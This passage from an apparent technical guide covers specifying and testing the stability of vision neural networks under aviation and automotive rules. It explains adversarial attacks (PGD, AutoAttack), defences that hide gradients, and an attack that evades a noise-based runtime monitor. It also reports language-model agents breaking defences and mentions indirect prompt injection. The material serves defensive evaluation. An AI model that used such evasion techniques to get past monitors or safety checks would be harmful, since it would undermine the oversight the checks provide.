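None of these road and general standards gives a number comparable to 8/255 for a camera. This is reasonable because a suitable limit depends on the camera, the task and what happens after a wrong output. But it means two developers can follow the same standard and test against very different changes.

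### Safety rules and security rules

The EU's AI Act, a law that covers AI across most industries, addresses ordinary disturbances and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs of Article 15. Under paragraph 4, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers can achieve this with redundancy or backup plans for when something fails. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to change what a system does. It lists adversarial examples and manipulated training data among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate.

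Supporting standards follow the same division. The draft described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue for high-risk systems. ETSI EN 304 223, a published European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems that use deep neural networks. It addresses risks including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). Burbano and colleagues used this kind of attack when they showed misleading signs to a robotic car.

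Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The Act treats road vehicles similarly, through the vehicle approval rules.

Where the high-risk requirements do apply directly, they now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to these dates, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither date is a deadline for EASA's aviation rules.

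Dividing the rules by intent makes it unclear which standard covers some attacks on cameras. ISO 21448 clearly applies if a car misses a stop sign because of mud, but not if the cause is a crafted sticker, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The main security standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434, concerns the engineering of the vehicle's electronic systems, which an attacker with a sticker never touches. A manufacturer therefore has to make sure that one of its teams is responsible for such attacks. EASA's guidance has a separate chapter on information security, but the problem is smaller there because LM-13 also covers crafted inputs, whatever the intent behind them.

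Security rules and safety rules also call for different uses of the same evidence. Suppose a search finds an adversarial example near 300 of 1,000 runway images. A security engineer would ask how easily someone could create those changes in front of a real camera, while a safety engineer would ask how often noise or weather produces them by chance, which may be almost never. The 300 failures could therefore be a serious finding under security rules but a minor one under safety rules.

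## How is a stability requirement written down?

Safety standards for aircraft and cars mostly leave developers to decide how large an image change a network must withstand. A written requirement has to state which changes count, what must stay the same in the output, and whether this must hold for every change or only for nearly all of them. For a runway detector, the requirement might be that the label stays "runway" under every change of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel value. If the developer writes "99.9% of random changes" instead of "every change", a much more fragile network can pass.

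*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the changes a system must withstand from the aspect of its performance that must stay stable. It argues that the EU's AI Act and its supporting standards settle neither.

### From camera noise to a set of pictures

Suppose a camera adds independent random noise to every pixel value, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 brightness steps. Its pictures have 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values in total. The developer wants an L-infinity limit, epsilon, large enough to include the noisy versions of a picture.

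A single value moves by less than 5.2 steps 99% of the time. That limit would be too small, because about 1,500 of the 150,528 values would exceed it in a typical picture. For the whole picture to stay within the limit 99% of the time, the probability that any one value exceeds it can be no more than

1 − 0.99^(1/150,528) ≈ 0.000000067,

or about 1 in 15 million. A bell-curve number lands more than 5.4 standard deviations from its mean about that often, so epsilon has to be 5.4 × 2, or about 11 steps.

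Nearly all the patterns in the resulting box are ones the camera would never produce. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change to a picture by averaging the squared changes in its values and taking the square root. For camera noise, this figure is almost exactly 2 steps, and with this many values it practically never differs from 2 by more than 0.02. For a pattern picked uniformly at random from the box, it is more than 6.

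A requirement for every change in the box has to hold for the worst one. In the linear example with weights of 0.01, moving every value one step in the harmful direction reduces the margin by 5.9, and moving every value 11 steps reduces it by about 65. The camera's noise typically shifts the same margin by 0.03. A classifier with a margin of 10 would fail the 11-step requirement, although noise would never flip its label.

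An L2 limit fits the noise better. Nearly all noisy pictures are about 776 steps from the original in L2, so a limit of 780 includes more than 99% of them. The worst change within that limit reduces the margin by about 12, which is much less than 65 but still about 390 times the typical effect of the noise. Any set that limits only the size of a change will include patterns aligned to reduce the classifier's margin.

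A developer can avoid this by describing the cause of the change instead of the pixels. The fog described earlier varies only in thickness, so its perturbation set is a single series of pictures running from clear air to 30% fog, and the pixels cannot change independently. The developer then has to show that the fog formula matches real fog closely enough.

### A condition for every camera fault

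One method for deriving requirements starts from the list of thirty camera faults that Shahbeigi and colleagues used. Experts first keep the faults that change the brightness or position of pixels and drop those that only slow the camera or lose frames. They give each remaining fault a few states, such as no, low or high scratching of the lens, and note which faults occur together. They then list the possible combinations within each group of faults, an approach called situation coverage. Each combination becomes a condition under which the network must perform.

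In the paper's example, a car is 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing. Its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under all the listed conditions. Writing performance and conditions together is useful in practice because a failed test then points to a particular combination of faults.

The method's main weakness is that it defines severity by the effect on the AI. A scratch counts as "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians despite a "high" scratch would contradict itself. Engineers would instead need a physical measure, such as the scratch's width, and a formula for its effect on the pixels. The list also includes malicious attacks, but only as present or absent, without specifying what the attacker can do. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the method as a proposal, with illustrative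 expert judgements and no experiments. It helps developers remember the kinds of change to consider, but they still have to get the sizes from measurements like the noise figure above.

### Would an attacker make such small changes?

Many researchers justify small pixel limits by assuming that an attacker, rather than a camera, changes the image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this unconvincing. They identified more than fifty papers on defences against an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case.

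Real attackers usually aren't limited to tiny changes. Spammers design their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with visible changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier is better if it resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

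Their criticism concerns security claims, and they accept other reasons to study small changes. A safety engineer can use a small set to represent sensor noise or rounding, with no attacker involved. But then the engineer has to derive the set's size from those causes, and cannot adopt 8/255 just because researchers often use it.

### When a larger set makes a network less safe

Choosing a large box to be safe, when the right size is uncertain, can make the requirement impossible to meet. Suppose a grey vehicle on a hazy runway differs from the concrete by only 10 brightness steps. The pictures with and without the vehicle then differ by at most 10 steps in any value, so each lies inside the other's 11-step box. No classifier can label both pictures correctly and also keep its label throughout both boxes. The conflict already begins at 5 steps, because the picture halfway between the two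 then belongs to both boxes.

The vehicle is still detectable despite the camera's noise. If it covers 400 pixel values, their average varies by only about 0.1 steps from one noisy picture to the next, while vehicle and concrete differ by 10 steps. The task becomes impossible only because the developer represented the noise as a box.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem in trained networks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers. Networks trained, and in some cases proven, to resist changes of that size kept their original answer, which was now wrong. This failure is called excessive invariance. Such an answer counts as a success in certified accuracy, which is calculated on the assumption that the true class cannot change within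 the perturbation set.

Some evidence suggests that common image collections leave enough room between classes. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the epsilon that researchers normally use. That is reassuring for clear photographs, but haze reduces contrast and brings the classes closer together. A developer can check for a conflict by confirming that epsilon is less than half the contrast between the faintest object the system must detect and its background.

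### What has to stay the same

For a classifier, the simplest requirement is that the label does not change. Since a stable label can be wrong, the developer has to say whether it must match the network's original answer or the correct one. Forbidding every change can be stricter than necessary, because some changes are harmless. Zhao and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is dangerous but mistaking green for red only affects performance, so a developer could forbid only the first. Which errors matter most depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues note that a video filter for children should reject some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, and that the operator of a shoplifting detector may prefer false alarms to missed thefts.

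An object detector also draws a box around each object, and the box may move while the label stays the same. This movement is usually measured by overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves sideways by 10 pixels, the overlap is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82. If a box of 20 by 20 pixels moves by the same amount, the overlap is 200/600, or 0.33. With a minimum overlap of 0.5, the same shift would be acceptable for a nearby sign but not for a distant one. The requirement also needs a minimum confidence, since a small change to the image can make a box disappear.

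When the output is a quantity, such as the distance to the runway, the developer can set a tolerance for each image or limit the average error. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests an upper bound on the mean squared error over a data set, with high probability, for a given amount of input noise. The measure is quick to compute and does not require access to the network's weights. But an average can hide a dangerous error. If 99 distance estimates are off by 1 metre and one is off by 100 metres, the root mean squared error is only about 10 metres. A tolerance for each image would reveal the 100-metre error.

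### Every change, or nearly every change?

The strictest requirement allows no exceptions within the perturbation set. The alternative is to limit how often a random change may flip the output. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at a picture x is

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = f(x),

where δ is a random change from a stated distribution, such as the camera noise above. Some researchers compare the new label with the correct one instead. A developer might require that PR(x) be at least 0.9999, so that no more than one random change in 10,000 flips the label.

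Webb, Rainforth and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They argue that a large network that recognises objects in a car's path will almost certainly fail for some small change to its input. Once a tester has found one failure, the strict requirement gives no further information, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Most applications can accept some risk, so testers need only show that failures are sufficiently rare.

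Random sampling can miss rare failures. Webb and colleagues studied a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It was supposed to satisfy 500 properties, but it violated 172 of them on at least one input. Ten billion random samples per property found no violation for eight of those 172, while multi-level splitting found violations for all of them. This method starts with 10,000 random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to failing, creates new variations of those, and repeats. Each round narrows the search to a region about a tenth as likely as the last, so if all the inputs kept after six rounds fail, the failure probability is about one in a million. This network took only six numbers as input, but the method also worked on image classifiers.

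In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) suggest that training for the worst case lowers accuracy mostly because of a few rare changes to the picture. In their framework, a picture passes if no more than a chosen share ρ of random changes lead to an error. They prove that in some high-dimensional problems, training for this requirement does not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas training for the worst case does.

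Setting ρ for each picture is better than setting an average over all pictures. An average of 99% could mean that every picture fails for 1% of the changes, or that 1% of pictures fail for all of them. In the second case, an aircraft approaching a runway from certain directions might get a wrong answer in every frame. The requirement therefore needs both a tolerance for each picture and the share of pictures that must meet it.

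*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on both measures. The table shows four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 brightness steps. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy | Random changes withstood, on average | Pictures that withstand at least 99% of them | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
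|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.9% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

The adversarially trained network does best under both random changes and attack, but the two middle columns cover only pictures that each network classified correctly to begin with. The adversarially trained network initially classifies 83.8% of all test pictures correctly and keeps 99.6% of those under random changes, which leaves about 83.5% of the total. The ordinary network still classifies about 92.6% of all test pictures correctly. A requirement that leaves out initial errors could therefore favour a network that makes more mistakes in total. With larger random changes, of up to 0.12, the order reverses, and the adversarially trained network classifies about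 79.5% correctly, compared with about 44.6% for the ordinary one.

Probabilities have another advantage over a strict pass or fail, because engineers can weight them by how often each condition occurs. Zhao and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells and estimate, for each cell i, the probability Op_i that an input in operation falls there and the probability λ_i that the network then misclassifies it. The overall failure probability is

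λ = Op_1 × λ_1 + Op_2 × λ_2 + …

Suppose 95% of a runway detector's pictures are taken in clear weather, where it fails once in 100,000 pictures, and 5% in fog, where it fails once in 1,000. The overall failure rate is about 6 in 100,000, and 84% of the failures occur in fog. Further work on clear weather would therefore do little to reduce the overall rate.

### When the changes are not random

An attacker does not choose changes at random. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, since the failures may lie in a region too small for the estimate to register. For example, one of the networks in the table with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack withstands 99.1% of random changes. Against such an adversary, the distance to the nearest failure would be more informative.

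Even without an attacker, a developer rarely knows the exact distribution of the changes. Camera noise, for example, may be stronger in dark parts of a picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search for the most harmful distribution within a given size limit. They train a small network to generate noise that flips as many labels as possible. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 brightness steps.

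| Kind of change | Labels that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.2% |
| Bell-curve noise | 95.3% |
| Most harmful noise found | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0% |

The difference between the first and third rows comes entirely from what the tester assumes about the noise. If the generator could produce any distribution, including one that always makes the same change to a given picture, the result would equal the worst case. Wang and colleagues recommend the third figure as a cautious estimate, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. In their experiments, 84.2% of labels stayed correct under noise that depended on the picture, compared with 73.3% under noise that did not. The search had evidently missed more harmful distributions, because a generator that can adapt to the picture can also ignore it, and so should be able to do at least as much harm as one that cannot adapt.

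The form of the requirement also affects which network a developer ends up with. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) changes adversarial training so that extreme examples count for less. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way withstood 80.6% of large random changes, up from 77.0% with a standard method, but its accuracy under one common attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. A developer would prefer the new method if they had to meet only a probabilistic requirement, but not if they expected attackers.

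Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, associates worst-case results with security and probabilistic results with safety. This division is sensible if the developer can justify the distribution. Zhao recommends deriving the distribution from records of how the system operates and the size limit from the system's specification, but leaves a complete example to future work. A developer can write both kinds of requirement for the same network. For example, the network might have to withstand every change of up to 1 brightness step and, separately, all but one in a million samples of measured camera noise.

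### The pictures between the tested ones

Suppose a developer has shown that a network meets the requirement around each of 10,000 test pictures. The next picture from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of those perturbation sets. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, nobody can tell in advance whether there are adversarial examples near a new picture.

In a few cases, the developer can close the gaps. The fog in the earlier example mixes each pixel value with a grey of brightness 200, so each percentage point of fog moves a value by at most 2 steps. An 11-step box around a picture therefore also covers the same scene with fog up to 5 points thinner or thicker. Three boxes, around the pictures with 5%, 15% and 25% fog, cover every thickness from clear air to 30%. If the network is stable in all three boxes and gives the same label in each, it is stable across that whole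 range for that scene.

Covering camera movement takes far more boxes. At the edge of a white marking (brightness 250) on asphalt (brightness 60), a sideways shift of one pixel changes a value by 190 steps. An 11-step box covers a shift of about 0.06 pixels in either direction, so the developer needs nine boxes for each pixel of sideways movement. Six numbers describe a camera's position and orientation. If each required 1,000 boxes, one runway under one kind of light would require 10^18 boxes.

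Zhao and colleagues encountered a related problem when they tried to cover an entire input space. Their demonstration had only two inputs, divided into 62,500 cells. Some cells contained no data, so the correct label there was unknown. As a stopgap, they used the label that the network gave most often to random points in the cell. A network that was wrong everywhere in such a cell would therefore count as perfectly reliable there. For a picture with 150,528 values, even if each value were split into only two ranges, the number of cells would have more than 45,000 digits.

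Developers can instead make a statistical claim about the operational design domain (ODD). If they draw 1,000 pictures at random from the ODD and the network is stable around all of them, they can be 95% confident that the network is unstable around fewer than 0.3% of pictures in the domain. This holds only if the sample reflects real operation. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers usually balance their data across categories, so rare conditions may appear too often and common ones too rarely. Developers also don't know from this result which pictures the network is unstable around. If those pictures all show wet runways at dusk, an aircraft landing in those conditions could meet one after another.

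## How is stability tested by searching for failures?

A tester can check a stability requirement by taking a picture that the network labels correctly and searching the perturbation set for a version that it labels differently. Since they cannot try every version, they can use attack algorithms, which follow the gradient towards the worst case, or random trials, which estimate how often an ordinary change causes a failure.

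### Following the gradient

An attack algorithm needs a number to increase. This number, the loss, rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With L for the loss, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step from the picture x with correct label y:

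x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y)).

The best direction can change well before the end of such a large step, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has left the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
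4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often hundreds of times, and check whether the label has changed.

As a formula, steps 2 and 3 are

x_(k+1) = Proj(x_k + α × sign(∇L(x_k, y))),

where Proj is the projection back into the set. Suppose a pixel value is 100, epsilon is 8 brightness steps and α is 2. The value may then lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. For an L2 limit, the attack moves along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole change if it gets too long.

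The tester usually runs PGD several times from different random points. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), these restarts let the attack explore more of the set, which helps especially against networks trained to resist attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, so a large number of steps does not show that a test was thorough. Their version starts with steps of twice epsilon and halves them whenever progress slows.

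The choice of loss made a bigger difference than the step rule. Across 43 networks, the improved step rule lowered average robust accuracy by less than 1 percentage point compared with the best fixed-step attack using the same cross-entropy loss. Replacing cross-entropy with a better loss lowered it by another 5.5 points.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how PGD can fail with cross-entropy. It gives "dog" a score of 437.9 and "ship" 60.75. The probability of "ship" is then about 10^−164, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero too, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Dividing all the scores by 100 keeps every label the same, but it raises the probability of "ship" to about 2%, and the gradient is no longer zero. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published network. Their cross-entropy attack left it with 79.7% accuracy, while other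 attacks reduced it to about 40%.

### Why a standard suite combines several attacks

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, the suite used to measure several of the robust accuracy figures above. It has no settings to adjust, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing them badly.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD. One uses cross-entropy. The other divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. The second attack also targets up to nine wrong classes, one at a time. On the four-pixel classifier, for example, an attack aimed only at the runner-up, "ship", darkens all four pixels and fails, but one aimed at "cat" succeeds.

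The third attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. A picture counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it.

The table shows three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each figure is the percentage of pictures still classified correctly after changes of up to about 8 brightness steps.

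| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | Smallest change | No gradients | All four | Designers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Modified training loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have rated the second network by far the best of the three, although its robust accuracy is zero. On the third network, the smallest-change attack found no failures and the attack without gradients did best.

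Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the other network, which its designers had tested with 180 restarts, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and results from newer suites are also presented as provisional. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds suites for three computing budgets and plots robust accuracy against the size of the change to the image, instead of reporting it at a single epsilon. It describes each result as an approximation of the worst case that a larger budget could tighten.

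### Defences that hid the gradient

Many published defences appeared to work because they made the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, if a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can still search for them by applying the rounding when running the network but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction.

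Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this technique and described two other ways defences hide gradients. Some defences change the picture or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice is wrong for the next. An attacker can average gradients over many random choices, as is done when designing physical objects to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Other defences process the picture through so many stages that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

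Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the better of them kept an accuracy of 47%.

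They also list warning signs that a test is failing because of hidden gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger epsilon does not lead to more failures.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

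A developer can also hide gradients by accident. Coarse rounding inside the installed network flattens the gradient just as rounding the pixels does. If PGD then finds fewer failures on the installed network than on the original, the attack may simply have stopped working. A tester can check by finding adversarial examples on the original network and running the same pictures through the installed one.

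### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, most designers knew about hidden gradients and tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether these tests were good enough. They broke all thirteen using only techniques that researchers already knew, though no single attack would have worked on all of them.

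One was the k-winners-take-all defence from the table above, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even tiny changes to the picture alter which activations are kept, so the loss changes in jumps, and the gradient at one point doesn't show how the loss changes beyond the nearest jump. The designers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced accuracy only to 18.5% on a network with the same defence, so even a good standard suite can miss failures that a tailored attack finds.

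Another of the thirteen defenses resembles a runtime monitor. It adds noise to each picture and raises an alarm if the scores change too much, on the assumption that adversarial examples are more fragile than ordinary pictures. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The monitor then caught only 17% of attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version. After they also made the examples resistant to noise, it caught none. A developer who tests a monitor only with standard attacks may therefore be measuring a peculiarity of those attacks.

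### Can AI agents do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. If so, every serious test would need scarce experts. Two members of the team later helped measure how much of this work language-model agents, which can read and run code by themselves, could do.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 75 implementations of defences, 51 from real research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and breaks the defence if it brings accuracy below half of the original level. The team had its agents work in four steps: run the network, make its gradient computable, try a single-step attack and extend that attack to many steps.

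In the results from March 2025, the agent that did best on real code got 31 of the 51 defences to run and obtained a gradient for 22. The single-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. Agents often failed because of old software, and none broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of one programming library. The cost was $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

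By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported better results. Their agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model they named, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. A manufacturer testing its own network has working, documented code, so its success rate might be closer to the higher figures, but production software is also much larger than a course exercise.

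These figures probably understate what agents can do now, because models have improved a great deal since. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents had invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argued that such a search should be the minimum test for any defence. Image classifiers may differ, but attack code for them is plentiful and a program can check every success. Each attempt costs a few dollars, so an applicant can hardly argue that a tailored attack is too expensive.

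### What a successful or failed attack proves

If the requirement covers every change in the perturbation set, a single failure disproves it, however the tester found it. Before counting a failure, the tester should save the picture with whole-number pixel values and run it through the installed network, because some adversarial examples no longer cause errors once their values are rounded. If the requirement only limits how often random changes may cause errors, one crafted failure does not violate it.

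An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these attacks, with these settings, found no failures. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must rule out every method of attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

AutoAttack left one network for handwritten digits with 93.96% accuracy, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The result is therefore unknown for only 64 of the 10,000 test pictures. Without the proof, the tester would know only that the true accuracy under attack is no higher than 93.96%.

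An unsuccessful search is more convincing if the tester also shows that the attack could have succeeded. They can raise epsilon until accuracy reaches zero, check for the warning signs above and run the same attack on a network known to be fragile. They should also report the losses, step sizes and restarts they used, so that others can see what they did not try.

### What 3,000 random trials show

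Random trials answer a different question, which is how often changes of a stated kind cause an error. If a network fails on a share p of random changes, it passes n independent trials with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n trials without failure is about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%.

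A tester needs about 3 million trials to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. A computer that processes 1,000 pictures a second can run that many trials with simulated noise in 50 minutes. Collecting 3 million independent photographs of real runway approaches would be far harder.

The trials must also be independent draws from the stated distribution. A camera recording 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, but these may all show the same runway in the same light and so provide very little evidence about other approaches. Repeating the test until the network passes also makes the result unreliable. A network that fails on exactly 0.1% of changes has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate runs of 3,000 trials. If developers retrain the network after a failure, they need a fresh sample.

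None of this limits the worst case. In the linear example with 150,528 values, suppose every weight is 0.01 in size and the margin is 1. An attacker who follows the gradient flips the label by moving each value one brightness step. If each value instead moves one step in a random direction, the chance of a flip is below 1 in 10^900.

### Tests that need no correct answers

Metamorphic testing changes an image in a way that should have a known effect on the network's output, and checks whether it does. Unlike most tests, it doesn't need a person to label each image with the correct answer, so testers can use large amounts of unlabelled video from test flights.

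A classifier's label is usually expected to stay the same. The one-pixel shifts described earlier are tests of this kind, because the researchers compared each network's label before and after the shift. Other outputs should change in a predictable way. If the tester moves the whole picture 10 pixels to the right, a detector's box around the runway should move by the same amount. If they mirror the picture, a runway that was left of centre should appear equally far right of centre.

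Suppose a detector finds a runway in a clear image but not after the tester adds light fog. If the runway is still plainly visible, at least one of the results must be wrong, although the test does not show which. The tester can combine this check with a search, for example by trying every fog thickness or rotation angle within the allowed range.

A network can pass by giving the same wrong answer both times, as the classifier that always answers "dog" would. The tester must also correctly specify how each change to an image should affect the answer. Mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, so a sign reader that gives both the same label has failed.

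### What EASA's research project recommended

MLEAP, the research project on approving machine learning, compared methods for testing stability and robustness. According to EASA (2024), this part of the project supports objectives LM-11 to LM-13, described above, and LM-02, under which applicants must state their stability and robustness requirements, including the acceptable levels.

The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) gives the following ratings, which are the contractors' views and do not bind EASA.

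| Purpose | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training procedure | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Stability of the installed model | Possible, with limited trust | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in rare or extreme cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible, combined with statistical methods |
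| Use on large problems | Needs human intervention | Possible by sampling | Possible, but only locally |

"Empirical" here covers only field trials, benchmarks and people judging a system's outputs afterwards. Galibert and colleagues suggest that such methods could be used for applications where failures matter less, because the methods depend on expert judgement and reveal little about why a system behaves as it does.

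Statistical methods measure performance on chosen test data. They are easy to run, but preparing suitable data takes a lot of work. The table has no separate column for attack algorithms. The closest match is a recommendation, under statistical methods, to generate extreme cases with or without access to the network's internals.

Overall, the project advises combining methods. That is sensible, but random sampling should be rated "suitable" only if the requirement allows a small share of failures.

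## How can stability be proved for a trained network?

A failed search for an adversarial example does not prove that the perturbation set contains none. Formal verification can settle the question. A verifier is a program that calculates a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. If this bound is above zero, the network gives every picture in the set the same label.

Any number below the true minimum is a valid lower bound, but one that is too loose is useless. If the margin never falls below 0.3 but the verifier can only show that it stays above −5, the developer still doesn't know whether the classification can change. Most verification research is about getting tighter bounds without spending days on each picture.

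### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks use a nonlinear operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

margin = h1 − h2 − 0.2

Suppose each input may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value at each step. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h2 between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.1. Because this is negative, the method cannot prove that the classification is stable.

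No input produces that margin. h1 equals 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and h2 equals 0.7 only when both are 0.6. The two neurons always rise and fall together, but the intervals do not record this.

A better method writes each neuron as an expression in the inputs. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so h1 is x1 + x2 and h2 is x1 + x2 − 0.5. In the margin, the inputs cancel out:

(x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.3.

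The margin is therefore exactly 0.3 for every input in the set, and the label is stable.

### When a neuron may be on or off

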